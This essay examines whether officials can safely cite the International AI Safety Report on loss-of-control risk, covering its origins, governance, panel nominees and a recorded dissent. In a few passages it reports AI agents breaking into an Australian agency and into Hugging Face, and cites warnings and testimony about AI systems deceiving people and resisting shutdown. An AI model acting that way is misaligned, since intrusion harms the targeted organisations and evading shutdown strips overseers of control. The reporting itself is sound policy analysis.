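# The International AI Safety Report as a source officials can cite on loss-of-control risk

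## What the Report is and where it came from

The International AI Safety Report is a scientific assessment of what advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do, what risks they pose and how well anyone can manage those risks. Governments asked for it at a 2023 summit in Britain, the United Kingdom commissioned it, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Its purpose is to inform policymakers. For example, an official who wants to tell her colleagues that humans might lose control of AI systems needs a source to cite, because some of them will take the claim for science fiction and she has no laboratory of her own.

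An official can cite two kinds of document on loss-of-control risk. The Report is a commissioned assessment, for which governments ask a group of experts to read the research and set down what it supports, with references that a doubtful colleague can check. The other kind is the open letter, a short public statement that usually makes a demand and takes its authority from the people who sign it. The signatories are usually scientists and public figures, and seldom states. But in September 2026, during the United Nations General Assembly, more than 20 countries signed a letter stating that AI must remain under human control, according to *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*, a newsletter issue from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Which kind of document is less risky for the official and her ministry to cite depends a good deal on who produced it, for whom and when.

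The Report covers general-purpose AI, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define in the latest edition as AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Chatbots built on models such as GPT-5 or Claude are familiar examples. The category also includes image generators and agents that carry out work on a computer with little supervision. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, qualifies because researchers can adapt it to many different jobs. A program that only plays chess does not qualify.

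In a loss-of-control scenario, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Bengio and colleagues judge that current systems lack the capabilities to cause one, though the systems are improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

In November 2023 the British government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The summit's declaration singled out risks at the "frontier" of AI, meaning the most capable systems, and named issues of control among them. The request for a scientific report also came out of the summit, though sources describe it differently. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) says the report was commissioned at the summit. Eight months later, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) said that the countries present had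 agreed to support its creation. The press release *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, says the UK government commissioned it.

The assembled governments gave a mandate for the Report, which was a request that it be produced and did not commit them to agreeing with its contents. The British government then commissioned it, and houses most of the secretariat in its AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models. Each edition bears a research series number from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) calls the Report simply "UK-funded". An official outside Britain may therefore be told that she is citing a British document. She can reply that other states also asked for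 the Report and sent people to advise on it, and that the British government agreed to leave its content to the scientists.

Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing. He is scientific director of LawZero, a non-profit research organisation, and scientific adviser to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that supplies the rest of the secretariat. *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'* (UN News, 2026) notes that he also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, so an official who cites both bodies is relying on two that he chairs or co-chairs. In *Yoshua Bengio: 'The ball is in policymakers' hands'*, an interview with the AI policy news site Transformer, he argued that an international agreement on AI is in the rational interest of various countries, and compared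 it with the way states have managed nuclear risks. He was speaking as a researcher and not as chair. A disclaimer in each edition of the Report makes a similar separation, though it probably won't do much to persuade a hostile colleague.

The interim edition came out in May 2024, six months after the Bletchley summit and in time for the AI Seoul Summit. Its title was *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which became the subtitle of the next edition and may confuse anyone searching for the series by name. Lee Jong-Ho, then South Korea's science minister, listed autonomous systems exceeding human control among the concerns about AI in his foreword. Later editions also had forewords by a British minister and a minister of the country hosting the next summit, which was France for the 2025 edition and India for the 2026 edition.

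The first full edition appeared in January 2025, ahead of the AI Action Summit in Paris. It was already slightly out of date, because the writing had finished on 5 December 2024 and OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had since released early test results for a model called o3. Bengio added a note saying that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning, one that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. He asked readers to keep in mind, when reading the risk assessments, that AI had gained capabilities since the Report was written.

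The shorter Key Updates were a response to this problem, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published in October 2025 on the day the first update came out. (Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl are the lead writers of the 2026 edition.) The first update covered the capabilities of general-purpose AI. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, by Bengio and 68 co-authors, is dated 25 November 2025 and covers technical safeguards and risk management.

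The second full edition followed on 3 February 2026, shortly before the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The table compares the three editions, using figures from their lists of contributors and tables of contents. The last column gives the number of pages before the reference list, because the references take up a large part of each volume. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a British research institute's summary, counts 1,451 references in the 2026 edition's 220 pages.

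| Edition | Summit | Experts | Nominating states and bodies | Pages before references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | Seoul | 75 | 30 states, EU, UN | 90 |
| First full, January 2025 | Paris | 96 | 30 states, EU, OECD, UN | 229 |
| Second full, February 2026 | New Delhi | over 100 | 29 states, EU, OECD, UN | 156 |

As of early October 2026, there was no known Key Update from that year and no known announcement of a third edition, a successor to Bengio or a permanent home for the series. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) reports that the next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. If a third edition also comes out shortly before a summit, it might appear well over a year after the second.

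The 2026 edition draws on evidence published before December 2025, so anyone citing it in October 2026 is relying on material at least ten months old. It could not cover a break-in at an Australian government agency in June 2026. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed that the intruder was a rogue AI agent from OpenAI, and the Center for AI Safety describes this as the first known case of its kind.

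### Why the counts of countries differ

Published counts of the governments behind the Report include 29, 30 and "more than 30", and an official who counts for herself can arrive at 31, 32 or 33. The counts differ because the membership of the Expert Advisory Panel, the group of nominees who comment on drafts, has changed over time, and because writers sometimes count the international bodies along with the states.

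The expert advisory panel for the interim edition had 32 members, nominated by 30 states, the European Union and the United Nations. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) joined for the January 2025 edition, bringing the total to 33. The UK government's membership page, *International AI Safety Report: expert advisory panel members*, updated on 4 July 2025, has 33 rows but only 31 names, because Australia and the Philippines had not yet named anyone. Both countries are on the 2026 list, but the United States, which had a Department of Commerce nominee on the July page, is not. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a summary on Bengio's website, therefore gives the figure as 29 nations, together with the three international bodies.

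The Chair's office used the phrase "more than 30 countries and international organisations" at the launch, in *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The phrase is correct because the total is 32, but it becomes misleading when shortened. *AI Safety Report 2026*, from the German technology news site heise online, refers to experts from "more than 30 countries". BISI refers to nominees from more than 30 countries as well as the EU, the OECD and the UN, which is wrong for the 2026 edition. An official would do better to write that 29 states and three international bodies nominated advisers.

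Bengio and colleagues say that over 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. The figure of over 100 experts also includes the panel and senior advisers, who read drafts and comment on them. BISI says that over 100 experts wrote the edition, a forgivable mistake because the introduction by Bengio and colleagues uses "writing team" for all of these people. If an official overstates the number of authors or countries, a critic can use the error to dismiss the official's case without arguing about loss of control.

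### What the 2026 edition covers and what it leaves out

The two earlier editions each discussed thirteen risks, while the 2026 edition discusses eight. After consultation, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid duplicating work on broader social effects, including that of the UN panel. They dropped the sections on bias, privacy, copyright, environmental damage, market concentration and the global divide in AI research, and added one on risks to human autonomy.

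Loss of control has had its own section in every edition. The section ran to three pages in the interim edition, ten in January 2025 and eight in 2026. The 2026 edition is about a third shorter than the 2025 one, excluding references, so the topic now takes up a larger share of the Report. Colleagues who open it will find the subject quickly, alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. A sceptic could object that the writers chose the eight risks partly because they are poorly understood, so a risk's inclusion doesn't show that it is likely. An official whose colleagues care mostly about privacy or copyright will have to send them to the 2025 edition or elsewhere.

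The other reason for the narrower scope is what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Governments that act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave their societies exposed. The o3 episode is a small example. Within weeks of the last draft, the systems had changed, and nobody outside the company had information about how the new model performed in real use.

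The dilemma is sharper for loss of control than for most of the other risks. Bengio and colleagues point to robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media, for instance, but write that the evidence for risks that may arise from future capabilities consists of modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. An official warning her colleagues about loss of control therefore can't show them victims, as she could with fake videos. She has to ask them to trust someone's interpretation of indirect evidence, so it matters much more whose interpretation it is.

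The Report makes no specific policy recommendations. Bengio and colleagues state this outright, the January 2025 edition contained the same rule, and *International AI safety report 2026*, the page where Australia's Department of Industry presents the Report, repeats it. An official can therefore cite the Report on loss of control without appearing to back a licensing law or a halt to development, but she cannot cite it as support for such a measure either. The evidence dilemma doesn't supply a recommendation, since it describes drawbacks to acting early as well as to waiting, and a colleague who prefers to wait can quote it just as accurately.

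## What makes a source safe for an official to cite

A source is safe to cite if using it to raise a claim is less risky for an official and her institution than raising the claim in her own voice. By this definition, a safe source can still be wrong. An official who cites a respected report that later proves wrong will probably keep her reputation, since many others relied on it too. If she makes a correct claim from her own reading, her colleagues might still consider her eccentric for a year before events prove her right.

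The argument for preferring the Report to an open letter on loss of control has five premises:

1. An official who says in her own voice that humans might lose control of AI systems risks ridicule or harm to her career.
2. She lowers that risk by attributing the claim to an outside source.
3. How far she lowers it depends on who commissioned the source, how its writers made it and whether it demands a policy.
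4. On these points the Report does better than open letters.
5. The Report contains enough about loss of control to carry her point.

If all five premises are true, the Report is the safer source to cite. The first two would favour any outside source, including open letters, so they can't settle which document to choose. The fifth is needed because a respectable source might contain too little on loss-of-control risk to be useful. Premises 1 to 3 are about officials and their audiences, and much of the evidence for them comes from outside AI, while premises 4 and 5 depend on the text and history of particular documents.

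### What it costs to speak first

ControlAI, a British campaign group, asks parliamentarians to back a statement that mentions the risk of extinction from AI. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, an account of that campaign, García Martínez recalls that the first staffers and MPs to see the wording all predicted that nobody would put their name to the word "extinction". The earliest supporters were the hardest to recruit, partly because taking a stance seemed riskier to them than to those who came later. In an earlier account, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) describes a staffer who thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" She found that view fairly common. An official who tells such a colleague that people might lose control of AI should expect at least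 some skepticism.

Specialists can be harsher. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, an essay published by Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, criticises a book by Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and three co-authors. It calls their account of security and artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of thinking, "riddled with contradiction". A mid-level official can hardly expect specialists to be gentler.

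The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians care more about avoiding blame than about earning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. This could explain why an official might keep quiet about a danger she believes in. By this account, she has little to gain from warning about loss of control. If the danger never existed, she looks foolish, and if her warning helped to prevent a disaster, the public still sees only that no disaster happened. But keeping quiet is also risky, because if something goes wrong, an inquiry may ask who knew.

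But the predictions of ridicule have not held up well. By February 2026, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's statement, which still had "extinction" in its first sentence. García Martínez is describing her own campaign, and people who accept a briefing on AI risk are probably more open to the subject than those who decline, but the number of signatories is public.

In the United States the change has been faster. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Senator Chris Murphy then described AI companies as in a "blind race to build a death machine first", and Representative Ted Lieu renewed his push for a kill switch. Axios'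 *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that people outside the AI labs increasingly hear such warnings as a safety alarm. The Office of Rep. Dave Min has posted on its website an account of a low-key roundtable where Min said he feared "a revolution" if Congress did not prepare for AI. His worry was broader than loss of control, but he evidently did not mind his constituents reading about it.

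All of these people are legislators, whose job is to speak up and who can be removed by voters but not by a line manager. Researchers at AI companies have some freedom too, since rivals would hire them. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Coxon also claimed that many executives and senior researchers soften their wording in the press "to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. If he is right, even people at the top of the field feel that speaking frankly could hurt them, though this is one man's account of his former colleagues.

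Premise 1 matters most for civil servants, but there is much less evidence about them. No known study has tracked what happens to officials who raise loss of control, whether in their own voice or with a citation. Such a study might compare promotions, or ask civil servants to rate a colleague who had raised the risk in a memo. Without one, premise 1 rests on people's expectations. That is enough to start the argument, because an official who expects ridicule will look for protection even if her colleagues would have listened politely. But if her expectation is out of date, she takes on the drawbacks of protection she doesn't need.

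### What a citation does to blame and to belief

A citation can protect a speaker from blame by people who reject her claim or later find it false. It can also persuade them that the claim is true, although one experiment found that it may make the claim less persuasive. Premise 2 is only about protection.

Mahr and Csibra (2021), in *The effect of source claims on statement believability and speaker accountability*, gave 427 online participants short everyday scenes in which two people contradicted each other. In one scene, the reader has missed a basketball game and asks two brothers how it went. A brother might begin with "I saw that" or "Somebody told me that", or simply state the result. Participants rated from 1 to 6 how much they believed each speaker. Then they learned that both speakers had been wrong, and rated on the same scale how much they blamed each one for misleading them.

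Compared with a plain statement, "Somebody told me" lowered blame by 1.54 points and belief by 1.73 points on average. Both effects were large, at roughly 0.7 and 0.8 of a standard deviation, and in the expected direction. "I saw that" made little difference to either, apparently because listeners take a plain statement about a particular event to mean that the speaker was there. The experiment therefore supports premise 2, but the words that shielded the speaker lowered belief more than they lowered blame.

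An official who warns about loss of control is in a different position from David and Carl. She would name her source rather than cite "somebody," which is about the weakest source there is. Mahr and Csibra note that the pattern may not hold when the speaker says whom she heard it from, since a doctor may know more about the cause of your symptoms than you do. Their scenes also concerned past events that someone could soon check on a phone. Nobody can look up whether future AI systems will escape human control, and if the official is wrong, her colleagues may never find out. Much of her risk comes earlier, when she gives the warning.

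Mahr and Csibra also mention an experiment by Collins and Hahn in which listeners thought less of speakers who made a false statement, even though the speakers had begun it with "I suspect that". If results can be compared across experiments, an official may therefore gain little by softening a claim she makes as her own and a lot by attributing it to someone else.

The name on a paper can make readers find it more or less credible. Carey Doberstein, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia, tested this on the province's civil servants. He gave them excerpts from policy research on the minimum wage and income splitting and asked them to rate each one on a four-step scale from "very credible" to "not credible at all". For half of the participants, he switched the authors' names at random and left the text unchanged. As he recounts in Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks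 Matter?*, the odds that a reader would put a paper by the Fraser Institute, a right-leaning think tank, in a higher credibility category were almost four times as high when it appeared to come from University of Toronto academics. When he attributed a paper by Toronto economists to a left-leaning think tank, its odds fell by 68%.

Readers in government trusted academics most, then think tanks, then advocacy groups. UBC Okanagan News' *Do think-tanks matter?* (2016) reports similar results among policy analysts in Ontario, Saskatchewan and Newfoundland, and *The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research* (2017) presents the replication. These experiments are closer to an official's situation than the basketball game is, because the participants were civil servants and the texts were policy research. However, they measured the credibility of documents, not what readers thought of a colleague who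 passed one on.

Campaigners use the same effect in person. García Martínez found that if she opened a briefing with "AI poses an extinction risk", the parliamentarian would ask how so, and she would have to prove it. When she instead quoted a 2023 statement in which scientists and company heads called the risk a global priority, and handed over the list of signatories, the parliamentarian would scan the names, sometimes with surprise. By her account, attributing the claim to named people, instead of making it herself as a stranger, both protected her and made the claim more persuasive. But she did not run an experiment, and she had reason to prefer the method that felt better in the meeting.

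An official may get less credit or blame months later for citing published evidence than for giving an opinion. Mirny and Spiller (2025) ran 13 preregistered experiments with 7,510 participants and found that people remembered who made a claim better when it was an opinion than when it was a fact, because an opinion tells us more about the person who holds it. The experiments concerned consumer topics, so applying them to ministries is a guess. But it seems reasonable to expect that colleagues will remember who said "I think we could lose control of these systems" better than who described the published evidence. The drawback is that they may also forget that the evidence came from the Report.

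An official can take attribution too far. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page on the website *If Anyone Builds It*, criticizes people who hide their fear of superintelligence and talk about job losses instead, since listeners are good at spotting dishonesty. The website accompanies a book which argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Citing a source for a view the official holds is milder and perfectly proper. But if she keeps saying "experts believe" after a colleague has asked what she believes, the colleague may conclude that she doesn't believe it or is afraid to say so.

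American politicians already often attribute the loss-of-control claim to others. If Anyone Builds It's *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?* collects their remarks, several of which cite unnamed people, such as "there are people that say it takes over", or "very, very knowledgeable people" who worry that humans will not be able to control the technology. One speaker mentions "Dr. Hinton", presumably Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who left Google to warn about AI. None of the speakers mentions the Report. Such vague attribution is close to Mahr and Csibra's "somebody told me", so it probably protects these politicians better than it persuades their listeners.

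### Three kinds of citation

How much the Report protects an official depends on how she uses it. In a bare mention, she names the Report without using any of its findings. A minister might tell parliament, "We welcome the International AI Safety Report and look forward to studying it." (This example is invented, as are the next two.) She has taken no position, so she needs no protection.

An other-risk citation uses the Report as a source on a danger other than loss of control. For example, a budget request might read: "The International AI Safety Report describes criminals using AI in cyberattacks. We request four more analysts." The department probably had enough evidence of cyberattacks to make this request without the Report. The citation may still help a colleague who later wants to raise loss of control, because people in the department will be used to seeing the Report in footnotes.

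Only a citation on loss of control tests the five premises. An invented entry in a ministry's list of risks might read: "AI systems operate outside human control and regaining control is very costly. The International AI Safety Report 2026 judges that current systems lack the capabilities for this but are improving in relevant areas." The official here raises the claim that might draw ridicule and cites someone else's judgment for it. In a real case, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, cited the January 2025 edition on loss of control at that year's Munich Security Conference.

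To test whether the Report protects officials who raise loss of control, a citation count should separate the three kinds of citation. A hundred bare mentions would show that the Report is respectable, but not that any official had used it to raise loss of control.

### What makes one source better cover than another

Researchers have also studied why decision-makers use some scientific assessments and ignore others. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, looked at water management in the United States, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. They concluded that information must be salient, credible and legitimate to have an effect. It is salient if it bears on the decisions its users face, credible if they think it meets scientific standards, and legitimate if they think it came from a fair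 and unbiased process that took account of different interests. The article *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) brought the same criteria to a wider scientific readership.

Cash and colleagues treat these qualities as judgments that an audience makes, so a report can have all three for one reader and lack one for another. They also think that each has a threshold, and in two cases excellent science did not make up for falling below one. Parties to the UN biodiversity convention largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment because it answered questions they weren't asking. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, participants from developing countries objected that it had too few scientists from those countries.

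The framework explains why decision-makers use information, but it carries over fairly well to the safety of the official who cites it, because each quality corresponds to an objection a hostile colleague might raise. The colleague can say that the source is irrelevant to the meeting, that it is wrong, or that somebody rigged it. A source protects the official to the extent that everyone else in the room would find these objections silly.

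Officials can seldom check the science of AI themselves. Cash and colleagues observe that people in this position judge credibility "by proxy", looking at the process, who took part and which organisations stood behind the work. Doberstein's experiments are a clear case, since his readers rated the same text differently depending on the name at the top. This supports the part of premise 3 about how writers make a source, or at least about which writers make it. He didn't test a label like "commissioned by governments and written by academics", so his ranking doesn't show where the Report would come.

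The evidence that it matters who commissioned a source is weaker. Doberstein varied the authors but never who commissioned the work. Cash and colleagues describe a tension that could help or hurt a document governments asked for. When decision-makers help to frame the questions, the answers are more likely to be useful to them, but outsiders may suspect that politics has shaped the science. A government commission may reassure a colleague who distrusts campaigners, but it will not reassure one who distrusts that particular government.

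The nationality of the people recommending a source can matter as well. Hawkins, in *International Diffusion of Development Knowledge*, describes a randomised trial that invited more than 2,000 Peruvian officials to learn from a website summarising over 400 studies. The officials were much more interested when the invitation came from American students than when it came from Peruvian ones. Telling them that other people were interested had no effect, so a long list of states or signatures may not impress officials. In Westminster, however, García Martínez saw support for ControlAI's statement begin to spread by itself after 40 or 50 parliamentarians had joined. The difference may be that taking a public stance is riskier than looking at a website, and therefore easier in company. If so, a long list of supporters does more to protect officials who cite a source than to interest them in it.

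Expert consensus is another proxy, but it can mislead on this subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that 78% agreed or strongly agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The same experts fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. An official who said that experts agree we may lose control would be overstating the result, and a critic could easily show it. Cash and colleagues warn that opponents of an assessment will play up whatever disagreement they find. A source that sets out the disagreement protects her better because it leaves the critic nothing to reveal, though it may also leave her listeners less alarmed than she would like.

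The last part of premise 3 concerns policy demands. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* reported in August 2026 that leading Democrats were avoiding a position on Senator Bernie Sanders's call to pause AI. In late 2025, Sanders had become the first member of Congress to support a moratorium on new data centres, and most Democrats whom reporters asked about it at the time rejected the idea. Less than a year later, candidates across the political spectrum were calling for pauses at state level. So a demand that is politically risky to be associated with one year can be ordinary the next. Demands also don't deter everyone, since a third of the parliamentarians in García Martínez's first set of briefings backed a statement that mentioned extinction and called for regulation.

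Sources that recommend policies create a special problem for civil servants. Britain's Civil Service Code, for example, requires officials to base their advice on evidence and to serve governments of different parties equally well. A civil servant who cites a document calling for a moratorium that her ministers have not adopted may look as if she is lobbying them. If the document only describes a risk, they may find it gloomy, but they have no grounds to accuse her of lobbying.

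A source that makes no recommendations is safer to cite in public, but it gives the audience less reason to act. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez halfway through an explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" In the terms used by Cash and colleagues, he found the risk credible enough but not yet salient, because it did not connect to any decision he could make.

### A minister, a civil servant and a defence official

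Suppose three officials each want to raise loss of control. The first is a minister answering questions in parliament. Her words go on the record and her opponents gain if she looks foolish, so she badly needs protection. A citation answers the question of where she got the idea, but not the obvious next question of whether she agrees with it. Peers repeatedly asked British ministers about superintelligence in two House of Lords debates in January 2026. A minister who cites a warning but won't say whether she shares it will look worse than one who never raised it. García Martínez makes a related point that parliamentarians who back a campaign have to explain why in their own words when asked. For the minister, then, premise 2 holds for about one exchange.

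The second official is a mid-level civil servant drafting a risk register, a table in which a department lists what might go wrong, how likely it is, how bad it would be and who is responsible. Few people outside the department will read it and no newspaper will mock her for it, but her manager may strike out the entry on loss of control as science fiction. She has to persuade him only that the entry is defensible, not that loss of control will happen. A reference in the last column is most of what she needs for that, and it also shows that she followed the evidence rather than a personal enthusiasm.

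A briefing from the House of Lords Library, which provides impartial research for peers, is a good model for her wording. It attributes the concern about loss of control to what "some experts argue" and adds that it is uncertain how likely or serious the risk may be. But her register has a column for likelihood, usually a number from one to five, and a statement of uncertainty doesn't supply one. Any number she enters will be her own judgment, which the citation won't support. If she leaves the column blank, the manager has his reason to delete the line.

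The third is a defence official in a meeting with colleagues from other agencies. The meeting is closed, so she has less to fear from the press than from those colleagues, who have their own budgets to defend. Closed settings protect speakers even when they cite nothing. In September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, held a forum at the US Capitol with the Future of Life Institute, which also paid for the project. About 80 people attended, some of them from government and national security institutions. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. The federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) records several speakers warning that AI systems might deceive people or avoid shutdown if doing so helped them reach their goals, but it names none of the speakers. Organisers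 use the rule for many subjects, so its use here doesn't prove that anyone feared ridicule.

The defence official mostly needs to persuade her colleagues, so she wants a source they already respect. The Report is one option. Another is written testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee, in which a witness from RAND, an American research institute with long ties to the Pentagon, described a loss-of-control scenario where an AGI would resist being turned off. She can also point to legislation, since it is hard to call an idea ridiculous when a state legislature has passed a law about it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) lists California's Senate Bill 53 and a bill in the US Senate, the AI Risk Evaluation Act, among recent legal frameworks that reflect policymakers' growing attention to loss of control.

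She can also frame the risk as a question her colleagues recognise. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes a politician who asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own advanced systems. That question makes the risk a matter of foreign capabilities, which defence ministries routinely deal with. For this audience she could reasonably open with the RAND testimony and keep the Report for the colleague who asks whether anyone outside the American defence world takes the idea seriously.

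## What government backing of the Report amounts to

An official may call the Report "backed by more than 30 countries" to reassure a doubtful colleague. The phrase appears to shorten a description from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, which said when the 2026 edition came out that it was "backed by an Expert Advisory Panel" with nominees from more than 30 states and other bodies. In that description, the panel backs the Report, and the governments' role was to choose their nominees. A colleague who hears the short version will probably assume that 30 governments have read the Report and agree with it, though none of them had to do either.

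### Who decides what the Report says

The rules are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a document of 33 short paragraphs. According to the UK web page for Bengio's January 2025 edition, the Chair and the Expert Advisory Panel agreed on them, so they are an understanding among experts that no treaty or government vote backs.

When work on an edition begins, each nation that attended the Bletchley summit may name one person to the Panel, and the United Nations may also name one. Governments have no other role under the rules. The Chair then appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers, taking advice from the Secretariat, the staff who run the project, but needing nobody's consent. He also decides the scope.

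The writers produce drafts, and the Panel meets at least twice under the Chair to comment on them. The Secretariat collates the comments and coordinates the edits. If members disagree, the Chair and the Secretariat look for a consensus, and the Chair decides if there is none. Members then see a near-final version. Anyone who still objects may have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix, but the Chair decides the final wording.

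A minister who dislikes the section on loss of control has no vote on it. She can ask her country's nominee to object, but the most the nominee can be sure of getting is a footnote. This makes it hard for any one state to weaken a finding, but it also means there was no point at which governments accepted the text. By contrast, governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line.

These rules may be out of date. The procedures for the Chair and the Panel covered only the first two publications, the interim and January 2025 editions, and the UK government wrote that the procedures should be reviewed before any further reports. By July 2025, the only change logged on the page with the Panel's rules was to the list of members.

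In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues give a shorter account of the process. Outside specialists read early drafts. The Panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society then read a consolidated draft, and the writing team takes up their comments "where appropriate". This account contains nothing about a right to print a dissent. An official describing the 2026 edition should follow it and not claim that a nominee who disagreed could have insisted on a footnote.

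The descriptions also differ on who had final say over the content. Under the 2024 rules it was the Chair, while in the 2026 edition the writing team "jointly had full discretion" under his leadership. In practice the two arrangements may be much the same, with the writers settling most questions and the Chair settling the rest. The abstract of the 2026 edition is less careful. It mentions over 100 contributing experts, a number that includes the Panel, and then credits "these independent experts" with full discretion. Anyone who copies that sentence into a memo will be telling readers that the Panel's government nominees controlled the text.

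### One nominee for each government

According to the same abstract, each of the 29 nations and three international bodies "nominated a representative". Panel members advise the Chair. The rules do not require them to clear their comments with a ministry, and do not let them commit a ministry to anything. The word "representative" is therefore unfortunate, because it suggests that they speak for their governments as ambassadors do.

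How useful a nomination is to an official depends partly on whom her government picked. According to the July 2025 membership list for Bengio's Panel, Canada chose its chief science adviser, and Britain chose the chief scientific adviser of its technology ministry. Brazil, Chile, China and India chose academics. Japan chose the chief technology officer of Sony, Türkiye chose an industry ministry director general responsible for relations with the EU and other countries, and the United States chose a deputy general counsel from the Department of Commerce. All of these people may know a good deal about AI. But a Canadian official can say "our chief science adviser was on the panel" and expect that to help persuade people, whereas a Japanese official may have to explain why someone from an electronics company was reading drafts for the government.

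Roughly half of the people on that list worked for a government or for the EU, which also makes the word "independent" awkward. Bengio and colleagues write in the 2026 executive summary that over 100 independent experts, including nominees, guided the Report. The writers were independent in the sense that no government could overrule them. But a serving civil servant on the Panel is hardly independent of her own minister, and a critic could point this out after looking up a few job titles.

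According to the list, panel members also "will share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries". A government that nominates a member has therefore supplied someone whose role includes publicising the Report at home, and an official facing a sceptical ministry could reasonably ask that person for help. But nominating a member does not commit the government to accepting the findings, and the minister who made the nomination remains free to ignore the Report.

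A government that nominates a member to the Panel has at least decided that the exercise deserves someone's time. It could evidently have left its place empty, since the United States has no nominee on the 2026 list. A nomination might therefore reassure a colleague who suspects the Report is a fringe document, but it is very little evidence of what his government thinks of the loss-of-control section, which most ministers may never have opened.

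### The dissent on record

One Panel member, Ciarán Seoighe, has used the right to print a disagreement. He was Ireland's nominee and worked at the time for the state research funder, Science Foundation Ireland. The interim edition of May 2024 ends with a page headed "Differing views", where Bengio records two notes from him.

In the first note, Seoighe was concerned that the Report's general tone was "excessively negative". He acknowledged that it describes the future of AI as open, but thought the language could leave readers feeling that the outlook for humanity was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers might therefore take less notice of the Report. In his second note, he asked for later editions to assess what generative AI does to education, democratic processes and the supply of information, to cover the range of regulatory approaches, and to deal with human rights assessments,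 whose absence he called a significant omission.

Neither note disputes a particular finding or mentions loss of control. A sceptic can still use the first note, since loss of control is the bleakest subject in the Report. An Irish official is in an especially awkward position, because if she tells a meeting that her government's nominee reviewed the interim edition, someone may answer that he found it too gloomy.

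The other 31 members put nothing on that page, and counting them as 31 endorsements would be a mistake. The writers had about six months, and a member who disagreed mildly, ran out of time, or saw no point in a footnote looks the same in print as one who agreed with every word.

Neither the January 2025 edition nor the 2026 edition has a "Differing views" page. In the January 2025 edition, Bengio and the other contributors write that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", but they do not say there who disagrees. An official can truthfully say that these editions contain no appendix of dissents. Saying "No country dissented" would be worse, because it makes the absence of a page sound like the result of a vote.

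Seoighe's complaint about tone may have had some effect. The January 2025 edition warns in a key finding that uncertainty about AI "can evoke fatalism", and says that the decisions of societies and governments will determine what happens. The interim edition made only the second point. His other request had less lasting effect, since the 2026 edition leaves human rights, fairness and privacy largely to other assessments. Ireland kept him on the Panel until at least July 2025, so nominees don't seem to lose their seats for dissenting.

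### What an official can truthfully say

Since October 2025 the Report's front matter has been blunter about what the Panel does. In the first Key Update, Bengio describes the Panel's contribution as "technical feedback only", in a sentence that does not appear in the contributor list of the January 2025 edition. He repeated the sentence in the second Key Update, and it is also in the 2026 edition. According to the next sentence, neither the Report nor the Panel endorses any particular policy or regulatory approach. Together, the two sentences rule out claiming a nominee's support for a law, but they leave open whether the nominee found the science convincing.

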